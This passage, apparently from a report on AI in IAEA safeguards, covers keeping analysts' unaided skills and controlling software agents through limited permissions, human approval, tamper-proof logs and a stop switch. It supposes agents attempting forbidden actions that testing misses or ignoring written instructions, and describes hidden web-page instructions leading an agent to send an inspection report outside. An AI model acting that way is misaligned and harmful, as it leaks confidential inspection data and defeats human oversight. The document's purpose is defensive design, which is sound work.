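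Verifiers should therefore schedule unaided work and measure the results. Suppose five analysts each review footage without the tool for four hours a month, or 240 hours a year in total. If the tool would have cut this to 60 hours, the practice adds 180 hours of work a year. That would reduce the net gain in the invented budget from 350 to 170 hours in the first year and from 750 to 570 in the second. Events that analysts find without seeing the tool's output are also useful for testing it.

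Twice a year, the tester should give analysts seeded material to review without the tool, then compare their scores with the original baseline. The material should include rare cases, such as a covered load or an unfamiliar route, because routine review doesn't give analysts enough practice with them.

New analysts haven't yet learned to review footage without the tool, so they should work by hand until they reach the baseline and only then start using it. This is particularly important at the IAEA, which normally limits professional staff to about seven years. Within a decade of introducing a tool, it could have few analysts left who had ever worked without one.

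### Software agents that act

A software agent can complete a task by carrying out a series of actions, such as searching archives, running other programs and ordering satellite images. When an ordinary classifier makes a mistake, it produces a bad alert, which somebody may notice before acting on it, but an agent may act on its own mistake before anybody notices. According to the IAEA's workshop, agents could automate repetitive work but would need strong protection against unauthorised access, data manipulation and unintended behaviour.

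The office should give each agent its own account and only the permissions its task requires. How freely an agent can act should depend on whether staff can undo the action and who outside the office would notice it.

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Search approved collections | The agent acts alone |
| Draft a note | The agent saves it in a separate folder; an analyst decides whether to add it to the case file |
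| Order a satellite image | An analyst approves each order |
| Change an alert threshold | The tool owner proposes it, the tester checks it and the manager approves it |
| Delete records or contact a state | The system blocks it |

Even ordering an image costs money and reveals to a commercial company where the inspectors are looking. Deleting a record could destroy evidence. The office should block forbidden actions in the computer system, because the agent may not follow a written instruction.

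Testing will not reliably reveal such failures. The workshop warned that agents can behave differently from one run to the next. If an agent attempts a forbidden action in 1 per cent of runs, there is an 82 per cent chance that 20 test runs will not reveal it.

Some permissions are dangerous mainly in combination. In 2025 the programmer Simon Willison warned against giving one agent private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out. In safeguards, hidden instructions on a web page could lead such an agent to copy an inspection report to an outside address. The office can prevent this by using one agent to search the web without access to confidential files and another to work with those files on an isolated network. Staff transfer material only from the first agent to the second.

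Human approval protects the office only if the analyst has time to think about each request. At 30 seconds each, an agent that makes 200 requests a day would take up 100 minutes of an analyst's time, and the analyst would probably soon approve them by habit. The agent should do easily reversible things alone, with approval reserved for the rest. For an image order, the approval screen should show the coordinates, dates and price as the system will send them, because the agent's summary could be wrong. The tester can plant a few requests that the analyst ought to refuse, to check whether the analyst is reviewing them carefully.

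The log should record what the agent read, each action and its result, the model version, and who approved what. The agent must not be able to edit the log. Auditors can trace a finished task from the first search to the final note. They should give extra attention to tasks in which the system blocked an action. The tool owner needs a way to stop the agent at once and cancel its access without shutting down the analysts' other software.

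The workshop found that small agents with a specific job were often more reliable than general ones. Even if newer models have narrowed that gap, a small agent needs fewer permissions, and a tester can check a larger share of what it can do.
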